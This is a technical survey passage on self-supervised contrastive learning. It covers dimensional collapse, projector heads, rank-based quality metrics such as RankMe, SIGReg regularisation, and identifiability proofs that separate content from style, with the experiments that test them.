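If augmentation is weaker than the data in every direction, a single linear layer keeps all its dimensions, but deeper networks can still lose some. To explain this, Jing and colleagues add a second linear layer, so that $z = W_2W_1x$.

Any weight matrix takes in a signal along certain perpendicular directions, stretches each component by a singular value, and sends it out along other perpendicular directions. Training gradually aligns the two layers, so that each output direction of the first becomes an input direction of the second. The network then behaves like a set of separate channels, each with one singular value per layer, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. These grow as

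$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = c\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = c\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2$$

where $c$ is the amount by which the data's variance exceeds the augmentation's along that channel. Each singular value grows in proportion to its own size and to the square of its partner's. If the two are equal and $c$ is constant, then

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{\sigma(0)}{\sqrt{1 - 2c\,\sigma(0)^2\,t}}$$

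If $c$ is 1 in two channels whose singular values start at 1 and 0.5, the larger reaches 5 by $t = 0.48$, while the smaller reaches only 0.57. With a single layer, both would have grown by the same factor, so the smaller would still be half the larger. With two layers, the ratio between the channels' variances in the embedding rises from 16 to about 5,800.

Since $c$ is the same in both channels, the weaker channel falls behind only because it started with smaller weights. Chance differences at initialisation can therefore make one feature lag behind another that is equally strong in the data.

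Because $c$ is positive, the singular values of even the weak channels grow in these equations. Jing and colleagues call the result low-rank, but they derive a widening gap between a few large singular values and the rest. Their simulations with 16 dimensions show such a gap, which widened with more layers and also appeared with nonlinear units between the layers. The alignment proof requires the singular values within each layer to be distinct. With randomly initialised weights, many are nearly equal, and the layers align only group by group.

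### What the projector protects

The loss acts on the projector's output, but engineers keep the representation that enters the projector. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a projector, this 2,048-number representation collapsed along many dimensions. With a projector, it did not. They then put various fixed and trainable components between the representation and the loss, and measured the readout of object class on ImageNet:

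| Between the representation and the loss | Readout accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5 |
| Trainable rotation | 52.2 |
| Trainable diagonal matrix | 60.2 |
| Trainable linear projector | 61.1 |
| Fixed low-rank matrix | 62.3 |
| DirectCLR | 62.7 |
| Two-layer nonlinear projector | 66.5 |

The results for linear projectors fit the account of aligned layers. The encoder's last layer can apply any rotation itself, so a projector that only rotates adds almost nothing, and one that only stretches does nearly as well as a full linear projector. If training pushes the projector towards low rank, a fixed low-rank matrix should do just as well.

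DirectCLR is the simplest version of this idea. It passes a fixed portion of the representation's 2,048 numbers to the loss, ignores the others, and has no trainable projector. The ignored numbers are still useful, since a readout from the selected numbers alone reached 47.9% accuracy, about 15 points below a readout from the whole representation. The loss affects the ignored numbers because the gradient spreads through the last block of the ResNet encoder to every channel of the block's input. The block adds this input to its output, so those channels also feed the ignored numbers. Picking a new random portion at every step, instead of keeping it fixed, lowered accuracy to 43.0%.

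Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse. They add that DirectCLR depends on the encoder's last block acting as such a projector.

Later work suggests that a projector protects the encoder because the drop in rank occurs mostly in the projector instead. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* compares spectra layer by layer and finds that rank drops mainly in the layer whose output enters the loss. The layer before the encoder's last has almost the same spectrum with or without a projector. Similarly, *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports that a trained linear projector does not have full rank. In *Towards the Sparseness of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), adding a linear or nonlinear projector restored full rank, but larger networks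 still collapsed.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, approach the projector through mutual information. Let $Z_1$ be the representation, $Z_2$ the projector's output, $R$ the training target, and $Y$ the label of the later task. They prove that

$$I(Z_1; Y) \;\ge\; I(R; Y) - \big[\,I(Z_1; Z_2) - I(Z_1; R)\,\big]$$

Without a projector, $Z_2$ equals $Z_1$, so the subtracted term is as large as possible and the bound is weak. A projector that passes on only what the training target requires makes that term smaller. In experiments on two small image datasets, estimates of the bound tracked accuracy closely across projectors of different depths and widths.

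Because $I(Z_1; R)$ cannot exceed $I(Z_1; Z_2)$, the right-hand side of the bound is at most $I(R; Y)$, the information that the training target contains about the label. A projector may let the encoder keep features that the loss does not use, but the bound does not guarantee that the encoder keeps them.

### Rank as a measure of quality

Computing a spectrum requires no labels, so a natural idea is to use it to judge encoders. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, summarise it in one number. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix that holds one embedding per row, then

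$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of their sum and the others for 10% each, RankMe is about 2.6. The measure therefore falls gradually as directions weaken, without requiring a threshold for counting a direction as lost.

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 models trained with five methods. Within a method, models with higher rank generally had better readout accuracy. Choosing training settings by RankMe instead of by ImageNet labels lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average. They warn that high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient, and that rank can be compared only between runs of the same method.

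A linear classifier cannot raise the rank of its input by more than one, so an embedding that uses too few dimensions cannot separate many classes well. But once the rank exceeds the number of classes, the theoretical limit on training accuracy stops rising. For a task with ten classes, increasing the rank from 500 to 1,000 does not raise this limit.

RankMe does much worse at comparing unrelated models. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, computed it for 260 vision models, and its rank correlation with linear readout accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 on six datasets. Part of this correlation came from the length of the embeddings. Dividing RankMe by the length left no significant correlation on five datasets and a negative one on the sixth. *IdEst* (2026) also points out that RankMe cannot exceed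 the embedding length, so two models with embeddings of different lengths get different scores even if they fill their spaces equally well. These tests are harder than those Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe for, but people who download finished models face this comparison.

Arputharaj and colleagues suspect that RankMe detects collapse reliably but is a poor guide to quality because it also counts directions unrelated to the classes. The best predictor in their study was intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the surface where the embeddings lie. They estimated it from each embedding's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Lower values went with better accuracy on all six datasets, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.76. This is compatible with the case for high rank, because a curve that winds through a hundred-dimensional space can have a rank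 of 100 and an intrinsic dimension of one.

### Losses that spread the embeddings

Barlow Twins and VICReg penalise correlation between embedding dimensions, so both would penalise the embedding with two equal numbers. But they apply the penalty to the projector's output, so the encoder benefits only indirectly. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* finds that Barlow Twins without a projector collapses more severely than SimCLR without one, even though the Barlow Twins loss then penalises correlation in the representation itself.

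Embeddings with uncorrelated coordinates can also leave most of the space empty. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) give the example of points arranged in an X. Each coordinate follows a standard bell curve and the two are uncorrelated, but every point lies on one of two lines. A loss that checks only averages, variances and correlations cannot distinguish this X from a cloud that fills the plane. They prove that checking any finite number of moments (averages of powers of the coordinates) also fails to distinguish some distributions.

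Their method, LeJEPA, therefore constrains the whole distribution of embeddings. It trains the encoder to give different views of an image matching embeddings, while a regulariser called SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Embeddings have this distribution exactly when their projection onto every line is a standard bell curve. At each training step, SIGReg projects the batch onto hundreds of random directions and measures how far the projections are from that curve.

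The argument for spreading variance equally across an embedding's directions assumes that the later task is unknown. When a linear readout is fitted by least squares, the uncertainty in its weights is proportional to the sum of the inverse variances of those directions. For two directions with variances of 1 and 1, the sum is 2, but for variances of 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same total, it is 10.5. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, with the usual penalty on large weights, there is always some task for which an uneven embedding gives a more biased readout than an even one. Their method, LeJEPA, needs no negatives, stop-gradient or slow-moving second network, and it reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a large vision transformer.

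Other groups report mixed results with SIGReg. In *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026), effective rank rose towards its maximum as the regulariser took effect. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) finds that negatives raise effective rank but do not stabilise it, while an explicit regulariser can. But in one of its configurations, SIGReg was too weak to counter the pull between views, and the rank stayed low.

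Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested whether SIGReg can detect collapse. They took batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined each batch to fewer dimensions, and adjusted the embeddings to minimize SIGReg. SIGReg's statistical test accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions as an isotropic Gaussian, and 90% of those confined to 32.

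The reason is sampling noise. Collapse makes some projections of a batch wider than others, but in a small batch the widths also differ by chance. With 48 of 64 dimensions in use, collapse contributes about 0.010 to the variance of the widths (each width is itself measured as a variance), while chance contributes about 0.008 in a batch of 256. Using more random directions does not help, because neither contribution depends on the number of directions. In a batch of 1,024, chance contributes only 0.002, and the test correctly rejected the collapsed batches.

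Das and Chaudhari also dispute the Gaussian target, under which an embedding's length is independent of its direction. The term that pulls views together multiplies their disagreement in direction by the squared length, so training can reduce this term by shortening the embeddings of ambiguous images. They replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on lengths and directions. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, readout accuracy was 78.9% with SIGReg, 81.0% with the separate penalties, and 80.0% when they also penalised dependence between length and direction. This suggests that the proof's worst case over all conceivable tasks poorly represents the tasks people actually have.

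### Full embeddings can miss a feature that thin ones keep

None of these measures or losses depends on what the dimensions represent. Suppose both views of every image contain the same ten random bits, and the encoder outputs each bit as +1 or −1. The ten outputs vary equally and are uncorrelated, so RankMe is at its maximum of 10. The views also match perfectly, so the VICReg loss is zero. But the embedding contains nothing about the picture. SIGReg would penalise it only because the outputs do not follow a bell curve, and ten shared random numbers drawn from a bell curve would satisfy SIGReg too. The LeJEPA proof for linear readouts does not rule this out, because it compares embeddings that contain the same features at different scales.

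An encoder that uses only one dimension can still separate two classes perfectly, for example by outputting +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. Class collapse pushes networks trained on labels toward using few dimensions, since the averages of ten classes span at most nine. Even the dimensionally collapsed representation that SimCLR produced without a projector was enough to classify about half of ImageNet's images correctly.

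Dimensional collapse can suppress a wanted feature when the embeddings stop varying along the direction that encodes it. Adding dimensions may help in that case, but not when a shortcut fills the new dimensions, as the varied backgrounds of Colourful Moving-MNIST seem to do.

The clearest evidence that the rank of embeddings can rise while linear readout accuracy falls comes from *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026). Kakati trained small LeJEPA encoders on simulated images with three known factors, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its energy. Both views of an image shared all three factors and differed only in their random grain. In nine of ten runs, a linear readout recovered the factors more accurately at first, but its accuracy then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Meanwhile, the loss kept falling and RankMe, a measure of effective rank, rose.

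Eight of the eleven label-free signals that Kakati tracked, including RankMe, gave the declining runs better scores than the stable ones. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe reduced the share of the factors' variation that the readout explained by a median of 0.21, which was no better than choosing the last checkpoint.

In nearly every declining run, the readout lost the same combination of the three factors but could still recover the others. Nonlinear readouts also declined, although an untested readout might recover the missing combination. Kakati suggests feature suppression as a possible cause, but it would have to remove something the encoder had already learned, much as Xue and colleagues' network unlearned its fine categories. Unstable optimisation is another possible cause. The experiment does not show whether contrastive training behaves this way,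 because an encoder trained with SimCLR's loss learned nothing from these images.

Raising SIGReg's weight to the recommended value reduced the number of declining runs from nine in ten to three in ten, and RankMe still rose in those three. Changing the views so that their shape factors were only partly correlated instead of identical worked better, and no run declined.

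## The proof that augmentations separate content from style

Kakati's encoders lost factors that both views of every image shared. Yet *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that an encoder recovers everything the two views share, and nothing else, if it gives both views the same output and spreads its outputs evenly. The proof is sound, but its conditions are stricter than they look, and the experiments on suppression don't meet several of them.

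### Content and style

In their model, a list of hidden numbers, called latent variables, generates each image. Some of them, the content $c$, are identical in both views of a positive pair. The others, the style $s$, may change:

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$$

The function $f$ turns latents into pixels, and the encoder has access to neither $f$ nor the latents. For each pair, augmentation gives new values to a random subset of the style variables. Style may depend on content. In photographs of dogs, for example, breed might be content and coat colour might be style, even though breed affects coat colour. Most earlier proofs of this kind required the latents to be independent.

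An encoder *block-identifies* the content if its output is $\hat c = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The output then determines $c$ and doesn't depend on the style $s$. The encoder doesn't have to give each feature its own output. Suppose the content is an arrow's hue and direction, both measured as angles. An encoder that outputs the hue and the sum of the two angles block-identifies the content, since subtracting the hue from the sum gives the direction. An encoder that outputs only the sum doesn't, because different pairs of hue and direction can have the same sum.

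### Three theorems and their conditions

Theorem 4.2 is about generative models, which learn their own version of $f$ and of the latents' distribution. If such a model has the same structure as the true process and reproduces the distribution of image pairs exactly, inverting the model block-identifies the content. Theorem 4.3 replaces the generative model with an invertible encoder. If there are $n_c$ content variables, the encoder block-identifies them when its first $n_c$ outputs always match across the two views.

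Real encoders are not invertible, since they reduce about 150,000 colour values to a few thousand numbers or fewer. Without invertibility, matching alone would permit complete collapse. Theorem 4.4 therefore adds a term that rewards spread. The encoder $g$ has $n_c$ outputs, each between 0 and 1, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

where $H$ is differential entropy. For outputs in this range, $H$ is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when they fill the unit cube evenly. The two terms correspond to alignment and uniformity, and von Kügelgen and colleagues treat the loss as the limit of InfoNCE with very many negatives. Every smooth encoder that minimises it block-identifies the content.

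The theorems share several conditions. One is that the function $f$ must be smooth and have a smooth inverse, so different latents always produce different images. This condition fails for scenes where one object can completely hide another.

The proof also requires almost every combination of latent values to have positive probability density. If brightness were a style variable that took only very low or very high values, and augmentation never moved an image between the two ranges, the images in a pair would always be both dark or both bright. An encoder could then represent whether an image is dark or bright without worsening alignment.

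Every style variable must sometimes change, including by small amounts. The changes must also have a density, which rules out the case where two style variables always shift by the same amount. Their difference would then stay constant, so it would behave like content.

Finally, whoever trains the encoder must know the number of content variables, because it sets the number of outputs.

### How the proof works

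The proof of Theorem 4.4 first shows that the lowest possible loss is zero. The loss cannot be negative, because distances are never negative and the entropy never exceeds zero. An encoder can reach zero by inverting $f$, discarding the style, and replacing each content variable with its percentile among images with the same values of the preceding content variables. Percentiles are evenly distributed, so the outputs fill the cube evenly. Since zero is attainable, every minimiser must match the views perfectly and fill the cube evenly.

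A minimiser matches the two views perfectly, so its output $h(c, s)$ can depend only on the content $c$. Suppose instead that the output changed with some style variable at some point. Because $h$ is smooth, one of its components would then strictly increase or decrease with that variable throughout a small region. Augmentation sometimes shifts the variable within this region, so the two views would sometimes have different outputs, and the average distance would be positive rather than zero.

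If the outputs of $h$ fill the cube evenly, they keep all the content. If $h$ ignored one of the $n_c$ content variables, its outputs would lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube. It could also lose information by folding, which means giving two content values the same output. For example, with a single content variable evenly distributed between 0 and 1, $h(c) = 4c(1-c)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The slope is zero at the fold, so outputs pile up there, and 10% of images land in the top 1% of the range. Smooth functions cannot fold without such a pile-up, which lowers the entropy. For several content variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues rely on a more general result from *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021).

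This step requires smoothness. The function $h(c) = 1 - |2c - 1|$ folds at a sharp corner, but its outputs remain uniformly distributed. An encoder that computes it has zero loss but maps $c$ and $1-c$ to the same value, so a regression on its output could predict $c$ no better than always guessing the average. ReLU networks, which are standard in image encoders, are piecewise linear and can compute this function exactly. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to them, although the encoders trained in the simulations did not seem to learn such folds.

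### Style that can be predicted from content

For those simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues drew five content and five style variables, mixed them with a random three-layer network, and trained an encoder with InfoNCE. They used a nonlinear regression to predict the true variables from the encoder's output and measured $R^2$, the share of variation the regression explained. $R^2$ for content was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every version, while $R^2$ for style was 0.07 when style was independent of content and 0.80 when it depended on content.

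An encoder that kept only content would score about as high as the second figure, so that figure doesn't show a failure to remove style. Each style variable in that version is a weighted sum of the content variables plus noise. If the random weights and the noise all have variance 1, five independent content variables explain about 78% of the variation in style on average.

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, repeated the simulation and varied the dependencies separately:

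| Dependencies among the latents | Content $R^2$ | Style $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Within content and within style | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| From content to style | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Both kinds | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The 0.52 is harder to dismiss, because in that version content carries no information about style. Daunhawer and colleagues point out that correlated content variables have fewer effective dimensions than variables. This leaves the encoder with spare outputs, which it apparently uses to encode style. Matching the output size to the number of content variables is therefore not always correct.

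### Causal3DIdent

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also built an image dataset, Causal3DIdent, in which all the latents are known. Each computer-rendered picture shows one of seven objects, such as a cow or a teapot, under a coloured spotlight in front of a coloured background. Ten continuous factors describe the object's position and rotation, the spotlight's position, and the hues of the object, spotlight and background. Some of these factors depend causally on others.

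When small random crops were the only augmentation, the readout predicted object class with an accuracy of 0.14, which is chance for seven classes, but recovered background hue completely. Adding colour distortion raised class accuracy to 1.00 and lowered the $R^2$ for background hue to about 0.02. SimCLR's colour distortion blocks the same colour shortcut in photographs, but in these images all the factors are known.

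Colour distortion cannot add information about the object to a crop, so information about the class must already have been available to the encoder when it trained on crops alone, but hue suppressed it.

On a strict reading, that outcome still fits the theorem. A small crop can miss most of the object, so augmentation does not always preserve class, and background hue comes much closer to meeting the theorem's definition of content. But once colour distortion changes the hue as well, hardly anything in the image is exactly invariant. The theorem therefore barely applies in the case where the encoder learns the class perfectly.

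Crops are a rough substitute for what the theorem describes, which is a change to the latents themselves. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the object's position directly, using a second rendered image instead of a crop, class accuracy was 1.00. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, made the comparison for several factors, again training with InfoNCE and one kind of change at a time:

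| Augmentation | Class accuracy | Corresponding change to the latents | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | Position | 1.00 |
| Large crops | 0.26 | Position | 1.00 |
| Rotating the picture | 0.29 | Rotation | 1.00 |
| Colour jitter | 0.90 | Hues | 1.00 |

The low score for rotation is more likely to come from how precisely the other factors match than from missing objects, since a rotated picture still shows the object. Both views of a rotated picture come from the same rendering, so they have exactly the same background hue. Causal3DIdent contains a finite number of renderings, so an experimenter who wants a scene with changed latents has to settle for a close match. In a later test on this dataset, *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) picked one of the 16 nearest scenes. In pairs chosen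 this way, hues match only approximately, while a discrete feature such as class can match exactly.

Even with changes to the latents, InfoNCE recovered far less than the theorem suggests. In the position experiment, a nonlinear regression explained on average only 28% of the variation in the continuous factors, although the changes did not target most of them. The encoder encoded every object's class but suppressed much of the information about these other factors.

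### Why the theorem does not prevent suppression

In the theorem, content is whatever augmentation leaves unchanged, whether or not people would call it meaningful. Chen and colleagues' random bits are content in this sense, and so are the colour fringes in Doersch and colleagues' patches if augmentation leaves them intact. An encoder that represents these features is behaving as the theorem requires.

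The theorem also requires the encoder to represent the rest of the content, but experimental results differ, partly because of the size of the output. In Robinson and colleagues' proof that an encoder can suppress a feature at the lowest possible loss, a single feature fills the whole output. Theorem 4.4 gives each content variable its own dimension, so an encoder that ignored one of them could not fill the cube.

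A bigger difference is how the loss measures spread. Suppose there are two independent content variables and an encoder has two outputs, but it uses only one output and keeps the other constant. Its points lie on a line, which has no area, so their differential entropy is minus infinity and the loss in Theorem 4.4 is infinite. InfoNCE penalises the same encoder only mildly. With very many negatives and squared distance as the measure of dissimilarity, spreading the unused output evenly over its range would lower the loss by about 0.15 at a temperature of 1 and by about 1.8 at a temperature of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, sending half the images to each end of the range would lower the loss more than an even spread does, by 0.38.

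Discrete features widen the gap between exact entropy maximisation and InfoNCE. An encoder that outputs only 20 random bits produces about a million distinct points, which have no volume, so their differential entropy is also minus infinity. An encoder that maximised entropy exactly would therefore have to use the picture too. But InfoNCE estimates spread from a limited number of negatives, and its loss stops improving after a few bits, which is why SimCLR did not have to use the picture. Theorem 4.4 avoids the problem by assuming that all latents are continuous.

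Mikulasch and Zenke have measured how much the entropy estimate matters. They simulated short sequences in which a hidden signal evolves over time, mixed each step with 15 dimensions of unrelated noise, and trained encoders that differed only in how they estimated entropy. One estimator, which judges density from the distances between points, corresponds to SimCLR. Another, based on the covariance matrix, corresponds to VICReg. The table gives the $R^2$ for the true signal:

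| Entropy estimator | 5 signal dimensions | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density (as in SimCLR) | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Covariance (as in VICReg) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Stein gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The kernel estimator would be exact with infinitely many samples, but with realistic batches it lost more than half of a 20-dimensional signal. The covariance estimator is exact only for bell-shaped distributions, which gave it an advantage here because the simulated signal was bell-shaped. The Stein method estimates the gradient of the entropy without first estimating the density, and does not require a bell-shaped signal.

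All of this applies only to encoders at the minimum. Training can stop before reaching it, or favour simple features on the way there, and Theorem 4.4 doesn't cover either case.

### Features that change by different amounts

Real augmentations do not divide features neatly into those that change and those that stay fixed. Blurring softens an edge slightly, while a tight crop can remove most of an object. Zimmermann and colleagues had already analysed a case in which nothing stays fixed. In their model, the latents are spread uniformly over a sphere, and the positive's latents follow a symmetric distribution around the anchor's, so they vary equally in every direction. They prove that an encoder that minimises InfoNCE with infinitely many negatives recovers all the latents up to a rotation or reflection, if its similarity measure has the same form as that distribution.

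This is much stronger than block-identification, which permits any invertible distortion of the content. The random variation makes the difference, because it works as a ruler. With enough negatives, InfoNCE measures how well the encoder predicts the probability of each possible positive. The prediction is perfect only if

$$\kappa\, z^\top \tilde z = h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)$$

for all pairs of latents $z$ and $\tilde z$, where $\kappa$ sets how tight the cloud is and $h$ maps true latents to the encoder's output, scaled to absorb the temperature. An encoder that satisfies this equation preserves all angles between latents, and only rotations and reflections do that. Content that never changes provides no such ruler. Zimmermann and colleagues prove a similar result for latents in a box or another convex region, where the encoder recovers them up to a linear map and a shift.

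The guarantee depends on the equal variation. When Zaliaduonis and colleagues held one factor constant, the encoder lost nearly all the others. In *Content suppresses style*, Reizinger and Brendel describe InfoNCE's general tendency to favour features that vary little within a pair and suppress those that vary a lot. They prove that if at least one feature is constant within pairs, a low-rank projector can minimise the loss while making the output worse for later tasks.

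Rusak and colleagues give each latent its own amount of variation. The probability of a positive $z^+$ given an anchor $z$ is proportional to

$$e^{-(z^+ - z)^\top \Lambda (z^+ - z)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix, and a larger entry means that the latent varies less. Equal entries give the model of Zimmermann and colleagues. Making some entries very large and the others small approaches the division into content and style. In a simulation with ten latents, half of them more variable than the rest, InfoNCE recovered none of the variation in the more variable half ($R^2$ about 0).

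Their alternative, AnInfoNCE, learns a weight for each output dimension in its distance measure. Plain InfoNCE counts a mismatch equally in every dimension, so it heavily penalizes an encoder for representing unreliable features. With learned weights, the encoder can represent these features but give them less weight. Rusak and colleagues prove that AnInfoNCE recovers all the latents, up to rotations among those that vary equally. On handwritten digits generated from ten known latents, each with a different amount of variation, AnInfoNCE recovered 99.7% of the latents' variation, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE.

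On ordinary photographs, the same change made the encoders worse at recognising objects. Since nobody knows the true latents of a photograph, the researchers tested how well a linear readout could tell which augmentations a view had undergone, with chance at 50%:

| Training | Object class | Augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
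| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE without scaling embeddings to length one | 83.2% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

On Causal3DIdent, AnInfoNCE kept class accuracy at 1.00 and raised the nonlinear $R^2$ from 0.24 to 0.94 when the latents were changed directly. With the usual combination of augmentations, $R^2$ rose from 0.51 to 0.65 but class accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.84. The researchers conclude that augmentations don't vary the latents in the way the theory assumes. On handwritten digits, they found that augmented views could fall into two separate clusters, which no diagonal matrix can describe. A single augmentation caused no such trade-off, but training with colour jitter alone reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 48.6%.

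Even in the favourable case, linear regression recovered the latents less well than the theorem predicts, with an $R^2$ of only 0.38 compared with 0.94 for nonlinear regression. This may be because the latents of Causal3DIdent do not lie evenly on a sphere.

### Images with captions and views that share only some features

Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that one function $f$ produces both views, which is wrong for a photograph and its caption. Daunhawer and colleagues allow a different function for each view and add latents that affect only one view, such as camera noise or the phrasing of a sentence. With a separate encoder for each modality, minimising nearly the same loss still block-identifies the shared content. In their simulations, the learned representations predicted content with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 and modality-specific latents with an $R^2$ of zero.

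They then wrote captions for scenes like those in Causal3DIdent. Each caption gave the object's shape and rough position correctly. It also named the object's colour, but from a randomly chosen palette, so image and text agreed on colour only loosely. The encoders represented shape and position well once they had more than three or four outputs, and with more outputs they represented colour too. They mostly discarded the object's rotation and the background, which captions never mentioned. But the text encoder retained some information about which of five kinds of phrase a caption used, which could be read out with 48% to 80% accuracy. Phrasing is discrete, while the proof assumes continuous latents, and this mismatch may again be the reason.

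Output size therefore affects two failures. An encoder with too few outputs makes shared features compete, as in the arrow example, and one with too many has room for features that are only partly shared. Daunhawer and colleagues suggest deliberately using a small output to isolate the invariant features. That is sensible if those features are the useful ones, but it would also preserve an invariant shortcut and exclude a useful feature that matches less exactly.

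*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to any number of views, each of which depends on only some of the latents. For example, the views could be an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test of one patient. Content is now defined relative to a set of views, so the latents shared by the X-ray and the MRI scan are content for that pair, even if the blood test doesn't depend on them.

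Theorem 3.8 of Yao and colleagues shows that one encoder per view can recover the content of every such set at once, with binary masks selecting which outputs to compare for each set. The theorem applies to the lowest-loss solution whose masks select the most outputs, so the number of content variables need not be known, although the total number of latents behind each view must be. Finding that solution is a hard optimisation problem, and in practice they suggest tuning the content sizes. In their main test on images and captions, they gave the method the true content indices.

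Comparing several sets of views can separate features that one pair would leave mixed. If one pair of views shares latents 1, 2, 3 and 5, and another pair shares 1, 2, 3 and 4, the theory also identifies the block 1, 2 and 3. Latent 5 can be isolated only if it is independent of that block. In principle, adding a view that lacks a shortcut removes the shortcut from the features common to all the views, but someone has to know which view to add.

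Later proofs relax other assumptions. *SmartCLIP* (2025) covers captions that describe only part of an image, and learns a mask for each caption that selects the concepts that caption mentions. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) block-identifies the latents shared by each subset of modalities if shared latents may influence modality-specific ones but not the reverse. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) identifies both content and style from collections of images that differ in style, without requiring the two to be statistically independent. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) reviews this literature and remarks that self-supervised learning concentrates on designing the augmentation, and multiview learning on justifying the assumptions.

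### Shared features that are themselves noisy

Block-identification requires content to be exactly the same in both views, so it doesn't cover cases like video, where an object's position changes unpredictably between frames but is still worth representing. Mikulasch and Zenke prove a result for such cases. They define a latent variable as nuisance if the context, such as earlier frames, provides no further information about it once the signal is known. The signal may change randomly, as long as the context helps to predict it.

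For signals with bell-shaped random changes, they prove that a linear function of the embedding recovers the signal exactly. As in the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues, the randomness helps because it fixes the scale of the latents. The embedding may have more dimensions than the signal. The extra dimensions can contain only nuisance, and the loss does not force the encoder to remove it.

The proof distinguishes the effects of two training objectives that earlier work tended to conflate. Matching the distribution of embeddings to a simple model determines how the encoder arranges the information it keeps, while maximising mutual information ensures that it keeps everything the context and the observation share. The proof assumes that training achieves both objectives completely, which Mikulasch and Zenke describe as their strongest assumption. An encoder that has suppressed part of the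 signal violates this assumption, so the theorem applies only where suppression has already been avoided.

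## Methods meant to keep the suppressed features

The proofs that an encoder can recover every shared feature apply only when training has already avoided suppression. Several ways of avoiding it have known limits. Enlarging the embedding may not help because a shortcut can fill the larger space too, the joint loss needs labels, lowering the temperature captures one feature but loses another, and DirectCLR addresses collapse rather than suppression. Other methods alter the loss, add a second task, restrict the negatives or redesign the training data. It matters whether each method requires users to know in advance which feature is at risk, because those who most need it usually don't know.

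### A margin in the loss

Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification to improve all features at once, after finding that harder negatives improve some features at the expense of others. The method shifts the embeddings in whatever way makes matching hardest, computes a second loss from the shifted embeddings, and trains the encoder on the average of the two losses. The shift is supposed to remove the features the encoder currently relies on, so that the encoder has to find others.

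Let $v$ be the anchor's embedding, $v^+$ the positive's and $v_i^-$ the negatives'. An imagined adversary may move $v^+$ and each $v_i^-$ by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The directions in which the loss rises fastest are given by its gradients:

$$\nabla_{v_i^-}\ell = p_i\,\frac{v}{\tau}, \qquad \nabla_{v^+}\ell = -(1-p_+)\,\frac{v}{\tau}$$

where $p_i$ and $p_+$ are the shares of the total that the negative and the positive receive. Wherever the embeddings lie, these gradients point straight towards the anchor for a negative and straight away from it for the positive. The worst shifts are therefore $v_i^- + \varepsilon v$ and $v^+ - \varepsilon v$. Since $v$ has length one, they raise each negative's similarity by $\varepsilon$ and lower the positive's by $\varepsilon$:

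$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s_+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s_+-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i+\varepsilon)/\tau}} = \log\Big(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_i e^{(s_i-s_+)/\tau}\Big)$$

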